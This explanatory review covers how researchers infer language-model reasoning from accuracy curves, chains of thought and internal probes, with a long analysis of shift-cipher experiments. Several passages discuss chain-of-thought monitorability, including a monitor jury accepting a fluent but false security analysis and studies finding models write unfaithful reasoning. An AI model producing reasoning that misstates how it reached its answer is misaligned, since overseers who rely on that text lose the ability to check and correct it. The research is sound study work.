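# What accuracy patterns and written chains of thought reveal about how a language model reasons

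## Three kinds of evidence about how a model reasons

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. Run repeatedly, it produces essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs. It learns how to do this during training, rather than following methods that people wrote. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers that people can't simply read, so researchers have to infer how a model reached an answer. They use three kinds of evidence: the pattern of right and wrong answers, the reasoning that the model writes out, and their own measurements of the network while it runs.

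### How a model produces text

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, the network sends the whole text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer below. One such run is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes during it are called activations. The new token is then added to the end of the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

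Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The network can perform a huge number of operations in parallel, but the layers limit how many it can perform one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. If each step is an elementary operation such as adding two numbers, the longest path through one pass has at most 4,490 steps in the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter model. A step in the everyday sense, such as carrying a digit, takes many of these elementary operations.

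By writing down intermediate results, a model can carry out more dependent steps than its layers allow in a single pass. Suppose it has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340". On the next pass, 340 enters the bottom layer as part of the input, and the model can use all its layers again for the remaining work. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text somewhere, and they describe the text as a working memory.

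A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt asked for worked steps. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. This training mostly doesn't grade the chain itself. Korbak and colleagues say that training shapes the chain much as it shapes activations, through its contribution to the answer.

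A model can still work through a short chain of steps in one pass. For example, answering "What is the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands?" requires first identifying India. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such questions, reports evidence that early layers work out the linking item and later layers use it to reach the answer, with nothing written in between. How much serial computation a model can do without writing depends on its design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its measure of this computation closely follows the number of layers across openly available models and has grown slowly in recent years.

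The question came up again in September 2026 with OpenAI's Astra model. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, Kahn (2026) reported that the model sends text through some of its layers several times per pass. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, pointed out that this looping does not by itself suppress the written chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, as extra layers would. OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

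### Function, procedure and parts

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain how a system works: the function it computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A supermarket cash register illustrates these levels (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Its function is addition, its procedure might be to add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed, and its parts might be cogs or silicon. For a language model, "process" refers to the second level, the sequence of internal operations that leads from input to output.

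Different procedures can compute the same function. To add 7 and 5, a machine can count up five from 7 or look up the answer in a memorised table of the hundred single-digit sums. Both methods score 100% on these sums, so accuracy on them can't show which one a machine uses. But counting takes longer when the second number is larger, and a slip tends to leave the result off by one. Looking up an answer takes the same time for every sum, and the table has no entry for 7 + 12. Timing, types of error and performance on unfamiliar inputs therefore give information about the procedure that the score does not.

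New inputs do not always distinguish between methods, though. Counting up and column addition give the same answer to every sum. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, a table listing the correct output for every possible input can reproduce any function. Its size rules it out, since a table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries. A partial table combined with a few rules is much harder to rule out.

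This ambiguity occurs in real language models. A model may answer the Taj Mahal question by first identifying India, or because "Taj Mahal" and "New Delhi" often occur together in its training text. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance on two-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer from such direct associations.

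Researchers have nonetheless often relied on the opposite principle. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed methods for testing explanations of models and found that many rest on the unstated premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this premise without defending it, and the two adding machines refute it.

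### Accuracy, written reasoning and internal measurements

Accuracy is the easiest evidence to collect because it requires only the ability to ask questions, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a test from child psychology. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out, and the model is asked where he will look for it. A model that answers "blue" may have kept track of Maxi's belief, but it may also have seen the test and its answer in training or picked up on some surface feature of the wording.

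A model may explain in its written reasoning that Maxi did not see the move, but this explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The same network produces both the explanation and the answer, and its training text contains many explanations like this one.

Internal measurements address that question more directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. An intervention deliberately changes the activations or the written steps to test whether the output changes too. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues used both methods in 2024 on two small models, with stories like Maxi's. Their probes read the character's belief separately from what was true in the story, and pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance.

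Probes on their own can mislead, because a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself and a network may hold information that it never uses. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a related problem in a model that judged whether computer code was secure. Their probes detected from the activations whether the model's reasoning contained a given step, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But a classifier that saw only the written text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the words the model had just processed. The intervention was more informative. Removing the direction linked to spotting a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

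### From a curve to a process

Much of what researchers have concluded about model reasoning, from cipher decoding to long agent tasks, rests on accuracy curves, which plot the share of correct answers against a property of the task, such as its length. When a process predicts the curve they observe, researchers infer that the model uses that process.

As deduction this is invalid, because some other process Q may predict C as well. As evidence it can be strong or worthless, and Bayes' rule shows which:

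odds of P against Q after seeing C = odds before × (probability of C under P ÷ probability of C under Q)

If C is ten times as likely under P as under Q, observing C raises the odds of P over Q tenfold. If Q predicts C equally well, the odds don't change, even if the curve fits P exactly. The inference to P is therefore only as strong as the case against its rivals, including those nobody has thought of yet.

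Noisy reasoning, in which a system follows a correct procedure but each step has some chance of going wrong, produces a curve that comes up repeatedly. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the probability of success is 90.4% over 10 steps, 36.6% over 100 and 0.66% over 500.

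A system that recalls memorised answers without following any steps could have the same accuracy curve as the noisy reasoner. This would happen if the share of problems it had memorised shrank by 1% with each added step, because longer problems have more variants. The curve alone can't distinguish the two systems, but running every 100-step problem twice can. The noisy reasoner fails in different places each time, so it gets both runs right on about 13% of problems (0.366 squared). The memoriser succeeds on the same problems each time, so it gets both runs right on 36.6%.

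### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

A written chain of thought can be good in several unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought is monitorable if a human or automated reader can detect a particular property from it, even if the text is not a complete account. Whether it is monitorable therefore depends on the property and the reader.

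The adding machines show that these can occur separately. A program that looks up 47 + 38 in a table and then prints "7 plus 8 is 15, carry the 1" gives a plausible account that is not faithful. If it prints the memory address of the table entry instead, the account is faithful, but it convinces nobody, and most readers couldn't use it to detect anything. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of the remaining kind, an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users can learn to catch its mistakes this way, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the system decides.

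In the code-security study, Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked it to grade the analysis. The jury matched the human grades in every respect 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, it accepted a fluent account of a memory overflow that could not occur because the functions involved all stop at the same character. So a monitor can fail even where an intervention gives some sign that the stated reasoning bears on the answer, though a stronger monitor might well do better.

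Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading, since anyone who already knew the true process would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use substitutes, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Some researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether seeing the chain helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. If a is the observer's accuracy without the chain and b the accuracy with it, the score is (b − a) ÷ (1 − a), so a rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. This score calls for caution because, as with the imaginary highlighter, a text can help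 with prediction without describing the computation.

Models can write unfaithful chains of thought even when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found such chains on naturally worded questions by asking models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X.

### The dispute in 2026

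The journalist John Pavlus asked several of the people involved about the disagreement for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, summed up what is known in three points. Reasoning models work, in that they answer reasoning problems more accurately than ordinary language models. The text they generate is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. Much of that text is not even useful, since it can be removed.

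The researchers in the article accept the models' results but disagree about the process behind them. By then, those results included an OpenAI model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the written tokens work like mumbling to jog one's memory, and their meaning may be incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can see this in the chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

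Right answers alone are not enough to decide between Kambhampati's and Bubeck's accounts, because both predict right answers in mathematics and programming, where training can check every solution. The experimental evidence against taking chains of thought at face value is also limited, because many of the experiments used smaller open models. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings may not apply to the newest systems.

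Outsiders have few ways to check how a model reasons. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The company has not published raw chains from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the hesitation and backtracking in the original and add coherence that the original lacked. Probes and interventions require access to the network itself, and for the strongest models, only the developers have it.

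## Shift ciphers: four kinds of reasoning inferred from accuracy

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), researchers at Princeton and Yale, tried to infer from accuracy curves what type of reasoning language models use when a prompt asks them to work step by step. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one simple task, decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. These models were among the strongest of their day, but far more capable ones have since replaced them.

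### Decoding a word by hand

A cipher with a shift of 3 moves each letter three places forward in the alphabet, so m becomes p and "mariner" becomes "pdulqhu". Decoding moves each letter three places back.

The alphabet wraps around, so a follows z. A shift of 25 turns "mariner" into "lzqhmdq", and one can recover the word by moving each letter either 25 places backward or one place forward. In the shorter direction, a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) moves per letter, so a shift of 13 takes the most.

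This task lets researchers separately vary three properties that usually go together. The first is difficulty, which increases with the shift because each extra place means another move. The second is how common the shift is in training text. Internet forums use shift 13, or "rot-13", to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and tutorials on codes often use shifts 1 and 3. Shift 13 is the most common shift and also, for anyone counting in the shorter direction, the hardest. The third is how common the hidden word is. Researchers can choose a common word or a string of nonsense without changing the work needed to decode it.

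### Predictions from next-word training

The study grew out of *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argued that the problem that shaped a system helps to predict where it will succeed and fail. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. Since language models mostly learn by predicting the next word of internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text. They expected this even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should not matter.

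Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported this. GPT-4 decoded a shift cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. The type of shift also mattered. Shift 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as shift 12. GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" exactly from shift 13, but when the same sentence was in shift 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Similarly, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

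The 2023 cipher tests did not vary the number of moves systematically, and most of them used prompts without worked steps. Prabhakar and colleagues focused on varying the number of moves and using prompts with worked steps.

### The experiment

Prabhakar and colleagues built each answer from two tokens, one of three letters and one of four. This gave every answer seven letters and made differences in how a model splits words into tokens less likely to distort the comparison. They calculated the probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave each answer after the phrase "The word is", and sorted the answers into five bins by this probability. The bins ranged from common words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall" to strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx".

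Each bin held 150 words. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 of them at every shift from 1 to 25, which makes 12,500 problems, and set the other 50 aside to check a statistical model of the results. They used four prompts, each with one solved example:

- The standard prompt gave an encoded word and its solution, with no steps. For shift 13, the example was "fgnl", which decodes to "stay".
- The letter-by-letter prompt also showed f turning into s, g into t, n into a and l into y.
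- The arithmetic prompt numbered the letters from a = 0 to z = 25 and found each one by subtraction. For f, (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18, which is s. Here "mod 26" means adding 26 when the result is negative.
- The number-sequence prompt removed the letters altogether. Its example turned 5, 6, 13, 11 into 18, 19, 0, 24, which is "fgnl" and "stay" in numbers.

### The curve that each hypothesis predicts

The researchers considered four types of reasoning and worked out what accuracy curve each would produce.

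Symbolic reasoning applies exact rules without error. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher this way, so a system that reasons symbolically should score 100% at every shift and on every word.

With noisy reasoning, accuracy falls as the number of operations grows. If each letter takes k moves, a seven-letter word takes 7k, so the chance of decoding it is p⁷ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single move succeeds. The shape of the curve depends on whether the system always counts backward or takes the shorter direction. With p = 0.99, the two versions give these accuracies:

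| Shift | Moves per letter, backward only | Accuracy, backward only | Moves per letter, shorter direction | Accuracy, shorter direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93% | 1 | 93% |
| 6 | 6 | 66% | 6 | 66% |
| 13 | 13 | 40% | 13 | 40% |
| 20 | 20 | 24% | 6 | 66% |
| 25 | 25 | 17% | 1 | 93% |

One-way noisy reasoning therefore predicts a steady fall. Two-way noisy reasoning predicts a valley with its lowest point at 13.

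In the study, memorisation means solving tasks that were common in training but failing to generalise to others. If a model relied on memorisation, its accuracy would follow how often each shift appears in internet text, with a tall peak at 13.

A probabilistic reasoner chooses the most probable answer given the input, so it should do better on common words than on nonsense at the same shift. A word's prior probability affects the answer only when the decoding leaves some doubt, because otherwise only one answer would fit. Suppose the decoded letters favour "shrinez" over "shrines" by three to one, but "shrines" is a thousand times as probable in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds favour "shrines" by about 333 to one, so the reasoner will answer "shrines" even when the correct answer is "shrinez".

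These types can combine. A system could make more mistakes on larger shifts and also benefit from having seen shift 13 often, so the researchers looked for signs of each type in the same results.

### What GPT-4 did

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With the letter-by-letter prompt, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on the number sequences, and most of its errors there came from answers that ran out of space.

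Prabhakar and colleagues drew two conclusions from these averages. The first was that GPT-4 was not reasoning purely symbolically, because it could carry out the core operation in the number task, and a purely symbolic reasoner with that ability should also have scored 100% on letters. The second was that simple memorisation was unlikely to explain the results, because the written steps helped too much across the range of shifts. The first conclusion needs some care, because the number prompt told the model to subtract, while the letter-by-letter prompt left it to work out how to move through the alphabet.

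Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, then rose between shifts of 20 and 25. One-way noisy reasoning can't explain the rise, because it predicts that 25 is the hardest shift. Two-way noisy reasoning predicts both the fall and the rise.

GPT-4's accuracy jumped at shift 13, where two-way noisy reasoning predicts the lowest accuracy. It decoded 70% of the most probable words at shift 13, compared with 53% at shift 4, even though shift 13 takes more than three times as many moves. The researchers regarded this spike as a hallmark of memorisation. They focused on 13 because the other common shifts, such as 1, are also easy, so high accuracy there could come from either memorisation or noisy reasoning.

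The probability of the answer also had a large effect. In the least probable bin, GPT-4 decoded only 26% of the words at shift 13 and 8% at shift 4. Each percentage is based on 100 words, so chance could easily move any one of them by several points but is very unlikely to produce gaps of more than 40 points.

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Llama wrote out steps even with the standard prompt, because its training had included chains of thought, but the letter-by-letter prompt raised its accuracy further. GPT-4 was more accurate with the arithmetic prompt than with the letter-by-letter one, and its accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13.

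The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token it rates most probable. A purely symbolic reasoner would put all its probability on the correct letter, so temperature would not affect its accuracy. GPT-4 did better at low temperature, so it must have given some probability to wrong continuations. It still made errors at temperature zero, so random token choice was not the only source of noise.

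### The regression, term by term

Because the three factors act at the same time, Prabhakar and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the others fixed. This method models the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. With n for the shift, their model was:

log(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × input + b₂ × answer + b₃ × frequency + b₄ × n + b₅ × min(n, 26 − n)

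"Input" is the log probability of the encoded string according to GPT-2, included as a control in case some encoded strings are easier for a model to handle than others. "Answer" is the log probability of the correct word, so b₂ measures the effect that probabilistic reasoning predicts.

"Frequency" is how often the shift occurs in C4, a large collection of web text, and b₃ tests for memorisation. Using C4 assumes that GPT-4's training text contained the shifts in similar proportions. Since 13 is by far the most common shift, the frequency term mainly separates 13 from the other 24. A large b₃ therefore confirms the spike at 13 but is little evidence of whether accuracy follows frequency among the other shifts.

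The last two terms measure difficulty. Accuracy would depend on the shift n if GPT-4 only counted backward, and on min(n, 26 − n) if it took the shorter direction. Shifts 1 and 25 have the same value in the last term, so any difference between them has to come from the other terms.

Every term except the input's probability had a statistically significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. If one of these factors had no effect, data at least this extreme would occur less than once in a thousand trillion experiments. But a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, and with thousands of problems even a modest effect can produce a tiny p-value. The formula also has no term for the individual word, although each word appears at all 25 shifts. If some words are easier than others for reasons that GPT-2's probabilities don't capture, the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

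The fitted model reproduced the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy, though not the exact curve. This supports the claim that all three factors matter. The regression does not test the further inference that these factors correspond to three processes inside GPT-4.

### Errors at 26 minus the shift

The individual letters that GPT-4 wrote gave more direct evidence about its method, because comparing each one with the encoded letter shows which shift the model applied. The researchers plotted these applied shifts for problems with true shifts of 20, 21, 22 and 23.

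The shifts implied by GPT-4's answers peaked at the true shift, as expected, but also at 26 minus the true shift. This second peak was at 6 for shift 20 and at 3 for shift 23. If GPT-4 had only miscounted occasionally, most of its errors should have been close to the true shift.

Confusing the two directions would produce this error. In a shift-20 cipher, the letter g decodes to m, which is 20 places back or six places forward. Someone who remembers to move six places but goes backward will write the letter a. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the two routes like this, and that part of what looked like random noise had a specific cause. The second peak appeared with both the letter-by-letter prompt and the arithmetic prompt, even though the arithmetic prompt spelled out the subtraction.

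An accuracy curve would have missed this, since miscounting and going the wrong way both lower the score.

### What the researchers concluded

Prabhakar and colleagues described the models' step-by-step reasoning as "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning". They saw this as a middle position in the debate about whether language models reason or memorise. They considered the decline in accuracy with difficulty a hallmark of true, though noisy, reasoning. The effects of frequency and answer probability showed that the reasoning was not fully systematic or abstract.

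They also found that the written steps affected GPT-4's answer but did not fully determine it. When GPT-4 wrote asterisks instead of letters, its accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. When it did write letters, its final word did not always match them. GPT-4 did about as well when the solved example contained random wrong letters, or used a shift of 14 although the description was of shift 13. The researchers took this to mean that the example mostly supplied a format.

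The main limitation they stated is that they studied only one task. They chose it because it separates memorisation from reasoning, which they noted most other tasks don't allow. The same mixture of influences may therefore not appear in, say, a mathematical proof. They also pointed out that each prompt contained a single solved example, although it showed several steps. They ran every evaluation once.

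### The same tests on a reasoning model

GPT-4 wrote out its steps because the prompt asked it to. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, and its additional training might have removed the influence of next-word prediction. To find out, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the 2023 tests on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

O1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, especially on rare versions of common ones. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

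The effect of frequency was harder to see. On the original problems, o1 scored about the same at shift 13 as at the much rarer shift 12. This could mean that frequency no longer affected it, or that the problems were too easy to reveal a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested o1 on problems with medium- and low-probability answers, which they knew were harder for it, and found that it did better at shift 13. They found the same pattern with sorting. O1 had been about equally good at alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with the letter i, it did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common task.

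OpenAI reported how many tokens o1's hidden chain of thought contained, which gave the researchers a measure similar to the time a person spends on a problem. The model used far more tokens for shift 12 than for shift 13, even when its accuracy was nearly identical. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, with accuracies of 99.9% and 100%. On each of the other three pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens for both tasks, so a rare task did not always take more work.

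The token counts show that o1 handled the two shifts differently, but not where the difference arose. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the model might favour probable text as it generates each token, as earlier models do, or that it might develop several lines of thought and tend to select those that lead to plausible answers.

### Later models and the limit at 100%

Tests on later models confirmed that the type of text matters. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words at each of several shifts. When the model wrote out its steps, it decoded all the real-word texts at shift 3, 80% at shift 6 and 68% at shift 9, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts at the same shifts. The common shift 3 therefore gave no visible advantage on nonsense, though 25 texts per figure may be too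 few to reveal a small one.

Musawi and Lu could see why nonsense texts caused trouble for reasoning models by reading their chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 decoded one nonsense text correctly but repeatedly wrote that the result might be wrong because it did not make sense in English. Alibaba's QwQ-32B often did the same and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. It got none of the nonsense texts right. At least part of this loss in accuracy came from a check that the model wrote out after decoding, which is sensible for ordinary messages. On a graph of accuracy, the loss would look like the effect of answer probability in GPT-4.

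Longer texts kept scores well below 100% even at the most familiar shift. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used passages averaging 134 characters, asked models to work out the rule from three examples, and counted an answer only if every character was correct. At shift 13, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83%, DeepSeek-R1 73% and o1 60%. Unexpectedly, o1 did better on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, scoring 79%, even though *CipherBank* rates Atbash as harder and rot-13 is popular.

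The best models made few errors on single common words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 words at each of the 25 shifts, drawn from the most probable bin in the 2024 study. With a simple step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 93.6%, 97.4% and 98.4% at its low, medium and high effort settings.

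o3-mini scored 98.4% on 625 problems, which means it made ten errors, fewer than one for every two shifts. This rules out a system that can handle only the famous shifts, but it doesn't distinguish symbolic reasoning from noisy reasoning with a very low error rate. If each one-place move succeeded 99.99% of the time, a noisy reasoner would decode 99.9% of seven-letter words at shift 1 and 99.1% at shift 13. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly a thousand words at each shift. The test also used only common words, so the score doesn't show whether o3-mini would do as well on nonsense.

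When accuracy is near the ceiling, details of the test can also affect scores more than the task does. Chen and colleagues tried another prompt, which asked the model to write down a strategy before solving the problem. O3-mini's accuracy fell to 72% at low effort, 31% at medium and 25% at high. The researchers traced the drop to answers in the wrong format, so these scores don't show that the model decodes worse the longer it thinks. With the simple prompt, accuracy rose with effort.

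Harder problems can bring the errors back, as they did for o1, but much harder ones lack what made shift ciphers useful. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a benchmark on which five frontier models broke between 65% and 86% of the cryptographic schemes that have known practical breaks. A researcher can't easily count the steps in such an attack. The training data may also have included the known breaks, so a correct answer could reflect familiarity, reasoning or both.

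## Shift ciphers: other processes that fit the same curves

Prabhakar and colleagues attributed the fall in GPT-4's accuracy towards the middle shifts to noise in a series of small steps, its jump at shift 13 to memorisation, and its advantage on common words to probabilistic reasoning. Other processes could have produced each pattern. There seems to be no published critique that examines these alternatives, so the rival explanations and calculations below are original analysis unless attributed.

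### A fall in accuracy without counting

GPT-4 wrote only one line for each letter, so if it moved through the alphabet one place at a time, it did so internally before writing the decoded letter. Prabhakar and colleagues inferred these steps from the accuracy curve and did not observe them.

A forward pass has the same number of layers whatever the shift. A large model may well have enough layers for a dozen moves, but each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the network would need a separate copy of the "move one place" operation at each of a dozen successive depths, and some way to stop after the right number.

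A network could shift letters without counting by recalling pairs of letters from a memorised table. The table would have 26 entries for each of the 25 shifts, or 650 in all. Neighbouring letters often appear together in lists and labels, so a model should recall those pairs most accurately. Suppose it recalls 99% of pairs one place apart, 98% of pairs two places apart, and so on down to 87% at 13 places. Its accuracy would fall until shift 13 and then rise again, because a shift of 25 uses the same neighbouring letters as a shift of 1.

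The regression's frequency term does not rule this out. To estimate how common each shift was, McCoy and colleagues searched web text for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" and "the next letter in the alphabet", then checked the results by hand. They counted documents that mentioned a shift, whether or not they contained encoded text. The count measures how well known a cipher is, not how well a model knows that q comes twelve places after e.

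A network could also number the letters and do one subtraction, whatever the size of the shift. The hard part would then be crossing the end of the alphabet. With a shift of 3, d decodes to a without crossing it, but c decodes to z. If the network takes the shorter direction and all letters are equally common, min(n, 26 − n) of every 26 letters cross the end. If it gets 26% of those letters wrong and all the others right, its error rate per letter is 1% for each place it moves, the same as with the letter table.

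For a seven-letter word, these processes give almost the same accuracy as counting:

| Shift | Counting, 1% error per move | Letter table or single subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 25 | 93% | 93% |
| 6 or 20 | 66% | 65% |
| 12 or 14 | 43% | 41% |
| 13 | 40% | 38% |

The study tested 500 words at each shift, so chance alone would typically move a mid-range accuracy by about two percentage points. That sample is too small to distinguish the two columns reliably.

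All these figures assume that errors on different letters are independent, which may be wrong. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models on shifting every letter of a string by one place, on addition, and on a task from quantum mechanics. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell more steeply as the strings grew than it would if errors were independent. But every word in the cipher study had seven letters, so such dependence would mostly change the overall level of accuracy. It would change the shape of the curve only if it were stronger at some shifts than at others.

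### How networks move along a sequence

No one appears to have traced how GPT-4 or a comparable model decodes shift ciphers internally. The closest internal evidence comes from smaller models and similar tasks, and it favours a single operation over counting.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had found that models represent months and weekdays as points around a circle, which had made it seem likely that a model would find the answer by rotating around that circle instead.

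They established this by moving activations between prompts. When they inserted the activations that encode the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Moving activations from a question about months into an addition problem made the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The addition happens largely in one layer, where 28 neurons perform most of it. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

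For offsets of up to one full cycle, most of the model's errors came on questions that wrapped around the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, the inserted activations still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. The single-subtraction account of the ciphers requires errors of this kind.

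Letters may work similarly. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in the text. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence. The same head can turn Monday into Tuesday and A into B. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained a probe to read the last digit of a number from one model's activations, then tested it on 102 items from other sequences, including letters. For 94 of them, the probe gave the correct last digit of the item's position in its sequence. So at least one model stores a letter's place in the alphabet in a form that resembles a number.

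This evidence is limited because Feucht and colleagues did not test letters or backward shifts, and they warn that other models may work differently. Models may not all use the same mechanism even to move one place along a sequence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three small models that continued sequences of days, months and numbers with 76% to 81% accuracy. In two of them, the leading candidates for a successor head attended mainly to the latest item, but in the third, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the item before that one.

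A model that subtracts once instead of counting is still doing noisy reasoning if the subtraction sometimes fails at the end of the alphabet, because it is applying a general procedure that works on any word but produces some errors. GPT-4's near-perfect scores on number sequences show that it could subtract reliably when the prompt laid out the arithmetic. The letter table challenges the study's conclusion more seriously, because a model that used it would be recalling each letter rather than working it out.

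More than one process could produce the errors at 26 minus the shift. The model could be counting in the wrong direction, or adding the shift instead of subtracting it, which gives the same letter. It could also be using a memorized letter table that records which letters are a given distance apart but not their order. With a shift of six, such a table would pair g with both a and m.

### Why shift 13 could be easier without memorisation

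Thirteen places is half the alphabet, so moving 13 places forward or backward leads to the same letter. A model that confuses the two directions will make mistakes at every shift except 13. According to Prabhakar and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4 confused them at shifts 20 to 23, so this might explain some or all of the spike in accuracy at shift 13.

Suppose a model counts in the shorter direction with a 1% chance of error per move, but goes the wrong way on 10% of letters. At shift 12, it gets a letter right with probability 0.99¹² × 0.9, or 79.8%, and a whole seven-letter word 21% of the time. Shift 14 gives the same result because it is 12 moves in the other direction. At shift 13, both directions lead to the same letter, so the model gets 0.99¹³, or 87.8%, of letters right and 40% of words. Word accuracy almost doubles at shift 13 without any memorisation.
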